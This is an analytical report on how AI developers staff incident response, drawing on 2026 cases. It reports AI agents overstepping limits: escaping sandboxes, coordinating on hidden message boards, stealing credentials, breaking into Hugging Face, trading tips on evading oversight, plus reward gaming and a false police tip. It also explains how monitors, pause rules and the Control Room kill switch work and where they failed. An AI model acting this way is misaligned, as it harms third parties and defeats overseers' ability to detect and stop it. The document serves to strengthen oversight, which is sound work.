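In August 2026 OpenAI set time limits for two of the six steps. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

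Both limits are targets, and together they allow up to an hour between the monitors first detecting trouble and a pause. OpenAI's rule at that time covered all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. After deciding on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

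The second half-hour is demanding for people on call, because someone who needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in loses half of the time for investigating. But the rule protects the company from slow responders to some extent, because an unresolved alert should lead to a pause. A team that arrives late and understands little should still stop the run, and the company then mostly loses training time.

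The rule requires people from three teams to be reachable. At eight people per rotation, Google's minimum for a single site, the three teams would need 24 people. Few companies would want 24 full-time incident responders, so companies with a rule like this probably have to rely on people with other jobs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it staffs its rotations.

### A three-minute arrival and a two-hour delay

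An incident on 20 September 2026 tested OpenAI's new procedures. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text when it found a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that one of its queries was for the capital of France.

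Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system caught the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and that a human reviewer started work three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

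A reviewer who was already watching the screen would have saved at most three minutes, or about 2 per cent of the total delay. The teams spent almost all the rest understanding the problem, deciding what to do and containing it. The August rule called for a pause within half an hour of the page for alerts of the highest priority. If this alert was one of them, the teams missed that target by a wide margin.

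The alerts themselves may have been part of the problem. When OpenAI looked further, it found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitors had sometimes underrated the severity of these cases. Mediafax adds that some assessments treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that it had not reached the internet. A responder who read such an assessment might reasonably have concluded there was no hurry.

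Experienced full-time responders might have seen through this sooner and known that the rule was to pause whenever there was doubt. But a part-timer could learn the same rule in a single drill, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reviewer that day was full-time.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* sets a limit of 35 seconds for halting a model's output after a decision to intervene. The limit covers only containment, not the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do about it.

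*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the system works. Control Room gives each research job an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends Control Room a termination request, and the inference engine then refuses the job's further requests. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the engine stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

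This is safer than relying on a job to shut itself down, because the researchers' code changes often and could fail to stop when told to. If Control Room breaks down, the engine rejects all requests, so a fault would interrupt research but wouldn't leave models running without a way to stop them.

A monitor can send the request automatically, so containment no longer has to wait for a person. This weakens the case for paying people to sit at a desk all night to press a stop button, and strengthens the case for having someone who can quickly work out what the model did before it stopped. That work matters because cutting off a model's output doesn't recover a stolen password or remove a program it has already planted on someone else's server.

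Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that customers use. Stopping a model already in public use may take longer at other companies. Z.ai, which has a 24-hour duty roster, told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. If a rollback took close to 12 hours, a responder arriving 20 minutes sooner would barely shorten the total response time.

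Prevention can also give responders more time. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. A model that gets through one barrier may still face another, so an engineer on call at home might arrive before any outsider is affected.

### Incidents that nobody notices

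Responding faster doesn't help until someone discovers the incident. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model run by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Assembling responders an hour sooner would have shortened that delay by less than 0.1 per cent. The responders also couldn't have contained the incident, because the harmful act was complete once the model sent the form.

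The dates of a similar case at OpenAI separate the delay in detection from the delay in notification. On 18 June 2026 an agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal, where it opened some private files as well as public ones. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. Detection took 54 days and notification another 30.

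More staff might have shortened both periods, though by doing different work in each. Before 11 August the company needed better monitoring, or people with time to search old records. Afterwards it needed investigators to establish what the agent had done and lawyers to decide whom to tell. None of this work required anyone to answer a page within five minutes. A full-time unit still has an advantage, because its members can search transcripts between incidents.

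The attack on Hugging Face also began with a gap in detection. It started in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, so those monitors could not have paged the incident-response team, however well it was staffed. However, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May.

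OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A part-time responder could have slept through the night and still had most of a day to stop the attack. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying what went wrong. Even so, better monitoring would have gained far more time in this case than any change to the roster.

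### Legal deadlines

Companies must also report some incidents to the authorities, but the deadlines are much longer than those for containment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The European Union's code of practice sets similar limits of 2 to 15 days.

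The California deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. These laws therefore put much less pressure on detection than on the work that follows it.

The shortest deadlines require weekend cover. If staff discover a life-threatening incident at six o'clock on a Friday evening, the 24-hour deadline falls on Saturday evening, and a two-day deadline would fall on Sunday. The company must be able to reach an engineer who can establish the facts, a lawyer who can judge whether the law applies, and a manager who can approve the report. All three can be on call from home and have other jobs during the week. For a 15-day deadline, ordinary office hours are usually enough.

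Writing the report may take longer than assembling the people. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report under the EU code should include a timeline, the harm caused and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective action and the root cause. Responders may not know the root cause within two days, but they will need accurate notes from the first hour. Someone should be assigned to keep those notes while the others work on containment, and the company must keep its records for at least five years.

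The work continues after the emergency ends. The EU code allows 60 days after an incident is resolved for a final report, so an incident that takes 12 weeks to resolve could keep the file open for 144 days (84 + 60). A part-time responder could handle it only if their manager agreed to release them for some hours each week for nearly five months. The code also expects companies to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and to give users and other developers a clear way to report it. This regular work has no end date, so it suits a full-time employee better than a roster.

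## Who recognises an incident and who may stop the work

A responder who arrives quickly may still conclude that nothing needs to stop. On-call staff at OpenAI reached that conclusion on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Other employees also saw part of the problem in time.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 is the fullest account of the response. Because OpenAI chose what to include, its admissions of error are more convincing than its explanations of those errors.

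### Eight weeks of warnings

During training and testing, AI agents that were supposed to work alone and offline exploited flaws in Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, to leave each other messages, reach the internet and eventually break into Hugging Face.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom the team told.

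On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI discovered only in July that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June.

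The agents then sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, preserved its stored files and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after opening a security incident, they had a rebuilt version running. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know the board existed, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June.

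OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The first runs they examined began at around 21:00 UTC. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 and had a new message board by the following afternoon.

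Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

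### A Sunday morning in July

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July. Responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation, and the agents did serious damage in that time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool flags unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool |
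| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the 5 July alert came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. Weekend staffing may therefore have affected all three responses, but OpenAI doesn't mention it as a factor.

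OpenAI doesn't break down the five and a half hours either. Responders had to find out which evaluation had triggered the alert before they could stop it, and the company was still developing tools to halt evaluations by type across all its systems. At 12:03, an on-call engineer with full authority to stop ExploitGym wouldn't yet have known that it was the problem.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

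Teams from across OpenAI then responded, reporting regularly to its executives, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Staff blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 23 July they had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down. Although executives backed the order, staff could stop only what they knew was running, and on 29 July they found another version from that family still active.

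### Why nobody stopped the runs sooner

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. Misalignment here means that the models acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI adds that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have" done so.

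Staff had seen the message board at least twice before the leaders responsible for incident response needed to know about it, but nobody connected the warnings. It was also unclear who could stop or restart the work. OpenAI describes the conclusion of 27 June as advice, without saying who received it or could have overruled it, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as a decision by the on-call staff. OpenAI also does not say who approved the restart on 7 July. It has since promised to clarify both kinds of decision, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

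OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff were full-time, so we can't conclude from the incident that part-time duty failed. On 27 June, a full-time security engineer could have given the same advice as a researcher taking a turn on call.

A lack of expertise explains only part of what happened. In June the responders worked out how the agents were communicating, and in July they diagnosed a serious break-in and repaired it within hours. But they seem to have missed what the behaviour meant. A security specialist who sees hacking during a hacking test might assume the test is working. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, would be more likely to ask why agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages.

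OpenAI accepts that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual safety and security categories, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. Some of those specialists may have worked nearby, since several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. They said this after the attack, so it is unclear how many of them knew it at the time.

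Missing monitoring explains what happened after the restart much better. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were off, and could have given responders more than a day's warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. But the alerts of 27 June and 5 July worked, and people investigated both. OpenAI also restarted the evaluations without the extra monitors, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

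It is plausible but unproven that OpenAI was under pressure to continue its evaluations. It uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long pause could delay a launch. But it did pause several evaluations while staff investigated the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem, which could by itself explain the quick restart. No public record shows whether a deadline also mattered. More evidence may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

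Unclear thresholds best explain the decision on 27 June. The responders knew that agents were coordinating and moving through the network, but OpenAI has published no rule from that time that required them to stop the run or call in another team. OpenAI's governance framework, issued a month earlier, dealt mainly with released models and covered internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk came from getting around oversight. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype, so the framework would have given responders little help. OpenAI's unpublished response plan may have been clearer.

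Wijk and colleagues can't settle which explanation is right because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation process and its planned repairs. But their findings show how quickly a restart can go wrong. Within three hours of the first message on the main new board, 53 agents had posted there. About 1,200 eventually used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

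More full-time responders wouldn't by themselves have provided the missing monitors or a clear threshold, but a small full-time core could have helped by keeping a single log of strange agent behaviour. Anyone who had read its entries for 26 May and 27 June would have had good reason to ask on 5 July whether the message board was involved again.

### OpenAI's new protocol

OpenAI is adding rules for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Severity triggers will specify which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. On 27 June responders had evidence of such coordination, so a trigger like this would have required them to escalate it even if they thought the evaluation was harmless.

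The protocol will cover problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts. This should help in cases like that of 26 May, when a team saw something odd but the information never reached the leaders who needed it. In September OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing misalignment. Under it, researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Employees now know whom to tell, but the framework depends on a few busy people recognising which reports matter.

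OpenAI also plans to name more precisely which teams must join a response, including security and safety staff. This would bring an alignment researcher into a case that at first looks like an ordinary break-in. The company doesn't say whether the people on these teams will have other jobs.

The last part of the protocol will set out who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Stopping and restarting should have different rules. One on-call responder should be able to order a stop, since a mistaken one usually wastes only some computing time. Restarting by mistake can do far more harm, and there is normally time to consult other people first.

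OpenAI already has senior bodies that could review a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group brings together safety leaders from several teams and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Either could have asked on 7 July why the reasoning monitors were still off, though neither could respond to a page within minutes.

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification before work begins, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. A responder who knows what a job was supposed to do can more easily tell when an agent has gone beyond it. Reviewers could also use this step to refuse evaluations with impossible tasks. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks,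 and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

In June the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new 30-minute paging rule, the most serious alerts should now lead to a pause if responders are still unsure. In August OpenAI was also working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time. When a pause is the default, a junior engineer on call doesn't have to persuade a senior researcher that the evidence justifies a stop, because the researcher has to show that it's safe to continue.

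This should make part-time duty safer, since it depends less on a responder's confidence and seniority. But staff still have to know the rule and be willing to use it. When an automatic stop failed in the September incident, confusion about whether to end the run helped keep it going. Drills should therefore include a failed automatic stop, so the person on call practises ending a run by hand.

Under a strict stop rule, people are also tempted to dismiss alerts, because every stop delays somebody's work. The people who judge whether an alert is real therefore have considerable power, even if they have no formal authority over the run.

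### Dismissed warnings at Anthropic

Anthropic has found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments, which contain the tasks its models learn from by trial and error and a way of scoring the results. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag such environments, and a person then decides whether each warning is justified.

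In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that this system was under strain by spring 2026 because the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, who the reviewers were or whether reviewing was their whole job. The cause may have been overwork, or reviewers may have seen so many false alarms that they stopped expecting real ones. A full-time reviewer with a long queue could easily make the same mistake as a part-timer.

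In June, OpenAI's responders accepted that the agents were behaving strangely but judged that the run could continue, whereas Anthropic's reviewers decided that there was no real problem. Better stopping rules would have helped at OpenAI, but they don't help when a reviewer has already closed the warning.

The dismissed flags mattered because flawed environments can teach a model harmful habits. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The publicly available models Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment concentrated bad environments, it exaggerates the effect of a few wrongly dismissed flags. Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed to its own incidents, but hasn't shown that any particular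 flag did.

Anthropic had already stopped work without waiting for an emergency. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Such a freeze affects every team that builds environments, so an on-call engineer could not reasonably order one without senior management's backing.

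The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. As a further safeguard, a second person could recheck a random sample of dismissals. Suppose reviewers dismissed 200 flags in a month, and the second person rechecked 40 and found that 4 of those flags were valid. The estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, or about 20 valid warnings dismissed that month. With a large enough sample, a company could compare the error rates of full-time and part-time reviewers.

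Anthropic also expects its reviewers to work more closely with the people who own the environments. Owners know how their tasks should work, so they can often explain a puzzling result. They also have a reason to want their environments back in training, so someone else should make the final decision.

### Whom the responders answer to

A part-time responder who stops a run may cause the manager who assesses their ordinary work to miss a deadline. A full-time unit with its own manager avoids this problem, but its members still work for a company that may want to keep an incident quiet.

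A separate case in 2026 raised that concern at OpenAI. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents spent about two months using a mostly dormant programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human oversight. They made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had put pressure on employees, which doesn't fully answer an allegation about executives. The dispute is about telling the public, but employees who fear trouble for doing that may also become more cautious about suggesting that a run be stopped.

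The dates suggest that OpenAI may have missed another chance to connect one warning with another. According to a timeline on software developer Willison's blog, agent activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June. Independent researchers found that visitors connected with OpenAI had been on the site before the edits stopped, and inferred that employees had shut the agents down. If so, someone at OpenAI stopped agents from using one improvised message board five days before on-call staff let them continue using another. In its statement on the wiki, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity.

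Outside investigators have no manager inside the company, but they depend on it for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

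Nolan quotes critics who doubt that such an arrangement can be independent. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that investigators in this position want to stay on good terms with the company. But OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data to address gaps they had pointed out, which makes their account of the agents more reliable. The evidence about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings is still incomplete, because the agreement did not cover it.

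OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should preserve their responders' decisions in the same way to help investigators. A note from 27 June showing who gave the advice, who accepted it and what the adviser's main job was would settle much of what remains unknown about the staffing.

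The US military has faced a similar conflict of interest in its response to sexual assault. Coordinators and victim advocates support service members who report an assault, and many did this as a collateral duty. *Hard Truths and the Duty to Change*, the 2021 report of the Independent Review Commission on Sexual Assault in the Military, recommended ending collateral duty for most of them and moving them out of the command reporting structure. The aim was for victims to get experienced, professional help from people who had no competing main job and didn't answer to a commander with an interest in the case.

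The commission made exceptions for ships, submarines and isolated installations, where a separate full-time post may be impractical. In September 2021, Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, approved a phased plan to carry out its recommendations. The services could not make the change at once because they first had to fund and fill the full-time posts and train the people in them.

Confidentiality and personal trust matter much less when an engineer investigates a model than when someone supports a victim, but the case for a separate reporting line applies better to AI companies. The commission treated this reform separately from full-time staffing, and an AI company could adopt either alone. A full-time responder whose manager also runs the training programme still has a conflict of interest. A part-time responder can be more independent if the company lets them stop a run without that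 manager's permission and asks someone else to assess their response work. A small developer, like a ship's crew, may have nobody to spare for a full-time post, but it can give its part-time responder a direct line to the chief executive or a board member.

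## How a surge of work changes the comparison

A serious incident can require more hours than a unit has, even if the unit has skilled members, a good roster and clear authority to stop a run. Someone has to search the logs, rebuild the affected systems and warn any outsiders the model harmed, and most of this work is due within weeks.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI company has 160 hours of routine red-team and response work a week, enough for four people at 40 hours each. Twice a year, a serious incident adds 3,000 hours of work that staff must finish within three weeks. That adds 1,000 hours a week, enough for another 25 people at the same hours.

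A full-time unit big enough for the peak would need 29 members. Over a 50-week year the company would pay them for 58,000 hours (29 × 40 × 50) but have only 14,000 hours of work for them (50 × 160 + 2 × 3,000), so utilisation would be about 24 per cent. If the unit suspended its routine work during incidents, it would need 25 members, and utilisation would be 28 per cent.

Suppose instead that the company employs a core of eight full-time staff. In a normal week they work 320 hours, half on routine work and half on drills, tools and searches of old records. During an incident they drop all of this and supply 320 of the 1,000 hours needed each week, which leaves 680 for other people to cover.

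If a trained reservist is 80 per cent as effective as a core member, after allowing for the time colleagues spend on briefing and checking, each reservist contributes the equivalent of 32 hours a week and the company needs 22 of them (680 ÷ 32 = 21.25). Untrained helpers might be only 40 per cent as effective, in which case the company needs 43 (680 ÷ 16 = 42.5). At the emergency managers' ratio of one supervisor to five responders, 43 helpers would need nine supervisors, but the core has only eight people.

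Training is the reserve's main fixed demand on staff time. If each of the 22 reservists trains for 16 hours a month, about the minimum that American tactical officers once recommended for part-time SWAT teams, the total is 4,224 hours a year, or 2.1 full-time posts of 2,000 hours each. Each incident also takes the reservists away from their main jobs for a total of 2,640 hours (22 × 40 × 3), or about 1.3 posts.

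With two incidents a year, the core and its trained reserve require about 12.8 posts (8 + 2.11 + 2.64). The core with untrained helpers requires 13.2, because borrowing nearly twice as many people outweighs the saving on training. Either option requires less than half as many posts as the unit of 29.

### When the ranking changes

The comparison depends heavily on how often incidents happen. The table shows the total staff time each arrangement takes, measured in full-time posts, including training and the hours people lose from their main jobs.

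| Serious incidents a year | Full-time unit of 29 | Its utilisation | Core of 8 with 22 trained reservists | Core of 8 with 43 untrained helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 19% | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 29 | 24% | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 29 | 34% | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| 8 | 29 | 55% | 20.7 | 28.6 |
| 13 | 29 | 81% | 29.5 | 43.8 |

With one incident a year, untrained helpers are slightly cheaper than a trained reserve, but the saving disappears if they are only 30 per cent as effective as the core team, because the company then needs 57 of them. With two or more incidents a year, the trained reserve is cheaper.

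The full-time unit becomes the cheapest at 13 incidents a year, or at 11 if it has 25 members and suspends its routine work. At 13 incidents, the company would be handling a serious incident in 39 weeks out of 50, and its reservists would have little time for their regular jobs. From the ninth incident on, the core of eight can no longer catch up on the routine work it has put off, so the last row includes 2.2 extra posts.

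Their managers would probably object much sooner. With four incidents a year, each reservist would spend 12 weeks on incidents and nearly five in training, about a third of the working year. A company in that position should enlarge its core, even though the reserve still comes out ahead in the table.

An extra full-time member may also take up less staff time than it seems. At two incidents a year, that person would replace 1.25 reservists and save 540 hours of their training and incident work. The post takes 2,000 hours, so the company needs another 1,460 hours of useful work from that person to make up the difference. That is 83 per cent of the person's time between incidents, which is achievable if there are enough old transcripts to search or tools to build. The large unit's utilisation is as low as 24 per cent partly because all such work is counted as idle time.

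Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they should expect a surge. OpenAI had at least two in 2026, one after the Hugging Face attack in July and another in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some people at OpenAI regard the July attack as a one-off and expect milder incidents now that controls have improved. Other AI executives and safety researchers told her they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

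Incidents can also overlap, especially when one disclosure prompts every company to search its records. Two of the example's incidents at once would require 2,000 hours of work a week. The unit of 29 could supply at most 1,160 hours, and the core with its trained reserve could supply at most 1,024, so neither could do much more than half the work on time.

### Anthropic's transfers and its July review

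In spring 2026, before it knew of any break-in by its models, Anthropic moved far more people than the example holds in reserve. In early April its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring and access controls could not handle.

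Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also rotated researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the 150 engineers all worked full-time for ten weeks, they contributed 60,000 hours, as many as 20 of the example's incidents would take.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Such criteria make it harder for a manager to take people back before the job is done. But nobody can say in advance when the people will return, so a company might want to add a date for reviewing the arrangement.

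This project was planned, so its leaders had time to explain the work to engineers who had never done it. They could also choose tasks that suited a large workforce, such as removing accounts that had permanent access to model weights and retiring old shared services. A company in the first hours of an incident cannot choose its tasks this way, so the transfers are weak evidence that it could use 150 untrained colleagues in an emergency.

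The project also had a large gap. Anthropic acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those involving outside partners. All three break-ins that the company disclosed in July involved the test environment of Irregular, one of those partners, and the earliest dated from April. Another 50 engineers would not have helped unless someone had told them to check whether the partner's machines could reach the internet.

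Anthropic's July review of old test records was real incident work, and it moved much faster. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday, staff had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July, the company notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

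The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. Even at one minute a run, reading them all would have taken 2,350 hours, or a week's work for 59 people. Software must have done most of the searching, so people could concentrate on the runs that looked suspicious.

The quick search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August. Acting quickly still helped, because stopping the evaluations on the first day kept new runs from causing the same harm while staff searched the old ones more thoroughly. Anthropic has not disclosed how many people worked on the review or whether any of them had moved to security in the spring, so the earlier transfers may not have made it any faster.

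### 33,000 hours on Log4j

In computer security, a single software flaw can create a large surge of work. Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j that gave attackers a high degree of control over systems containing the software. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents.

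That is 16.5 full-time posts for a year, or as much work as 11 of the example's incidents. The unit of 29 would have needed 28 weeks to do the work, even if its members did nothing else. The figure is one department's own count, and the Board chose it as an illustration, so other departments may have spent far less.

Much of the work was finding where the software was installed. Log4j had no customer list, and a department might have it inside a product without knowing. Researchers then found further flaws, so staff who had just installed one upgrade had to install another. An AI company faces a similar search if it doesn't know which of its past runs could reach the internet. Keeping an up-to-date record of this is dull work for core staff, but it could save reservists hundreds of hours in an emergency.

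According to the Board, the response often lasted weeks or months and delayed other mission-critical tasks, including the response to other security flaws. The core in the example runs a similar risk because it drops all its routine work for three weeks, putting off 480 hours of it (3 × 160). It could catch up in another three weeks by using the time it normally spends on drills and tools. But if the routine work includes checking new alerts, a second incident could go unnoticed in the meantime.

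A safer plan would keep two of the eight core members on routine work so they can continue to check alerts. The other six would supply 240 hours a week, leaving 760 for the reserve, which would need only two more people (24 instead of 22).

Log4j responders worked through weekends and the December holidays. Overtime like this can reduce the number of reservists a company needs. If everyone in the example worked 60 hours a week, the core would supply 480 hours and each trained reservist the equivalent of 48, so the company would need only 11 reservists to cover the remaining 520 hours (520 ÷ 48 = 10.8). It would need more if people worked less well in their sixtieth hour than in their first, or tired over the three weeks.

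The Board reports burnout among responders and warns that it could drive people out of the profession, but it offers little evidence of this long-term effect. It cites a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dated 17 December 2021, a week after the US government added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited. That was too early to know how many responders would eventually leave. Still, exhaustion is a good reason to use reservists to relieve the core team as well as to add to it.

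The organisations that coped best already had the technical resources to find affected systems and the procedures to mobilise their staff. The most mature ones brought together security staff, system operators and penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, and set up coordinating teams. Few organisations managed this. The finding supports keeping a prepared reserve, although well-prepared organisations probably also had more money and more full-time staff.

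The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) explained that even its Log4j review, which ran from February to July 2022, relied on staff borrowed from the existing resources of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The Board asked for structure, authority and resources that would let it last. A review like this can start weeks after the emergency, so borrowed staff are easier to use for it than for containment. But a company that expects to need such reviews regularly will want someone permanent to run them.

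### Pausing the risky work

A company can also reduce the number of people it needs by making less of the work urgent. After an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it would resume only after staff confirmed that they had closed the gap and testers attacked the system again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

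If a pause keeps the harm from growing, staff may be able to spread all 3,000 hours of the example's work over six weeks instead of three. The work then takes 500 hours a week, of which the core supplies 320. Six trained reservists can do the rest (180 ÷ 32 = 5.6), compared with 22 on the three-week schedule.

Some tasks can't wait, no matter what the company pauses. People whose systems an agent has entered need to know quickly so that they can change passwords and look for damage. NDTV reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it took 20 hours to investigate each case and explain it to the organisation, 100 cases would take 2,000 hours, two-thirds of the time an incident takes in the example.

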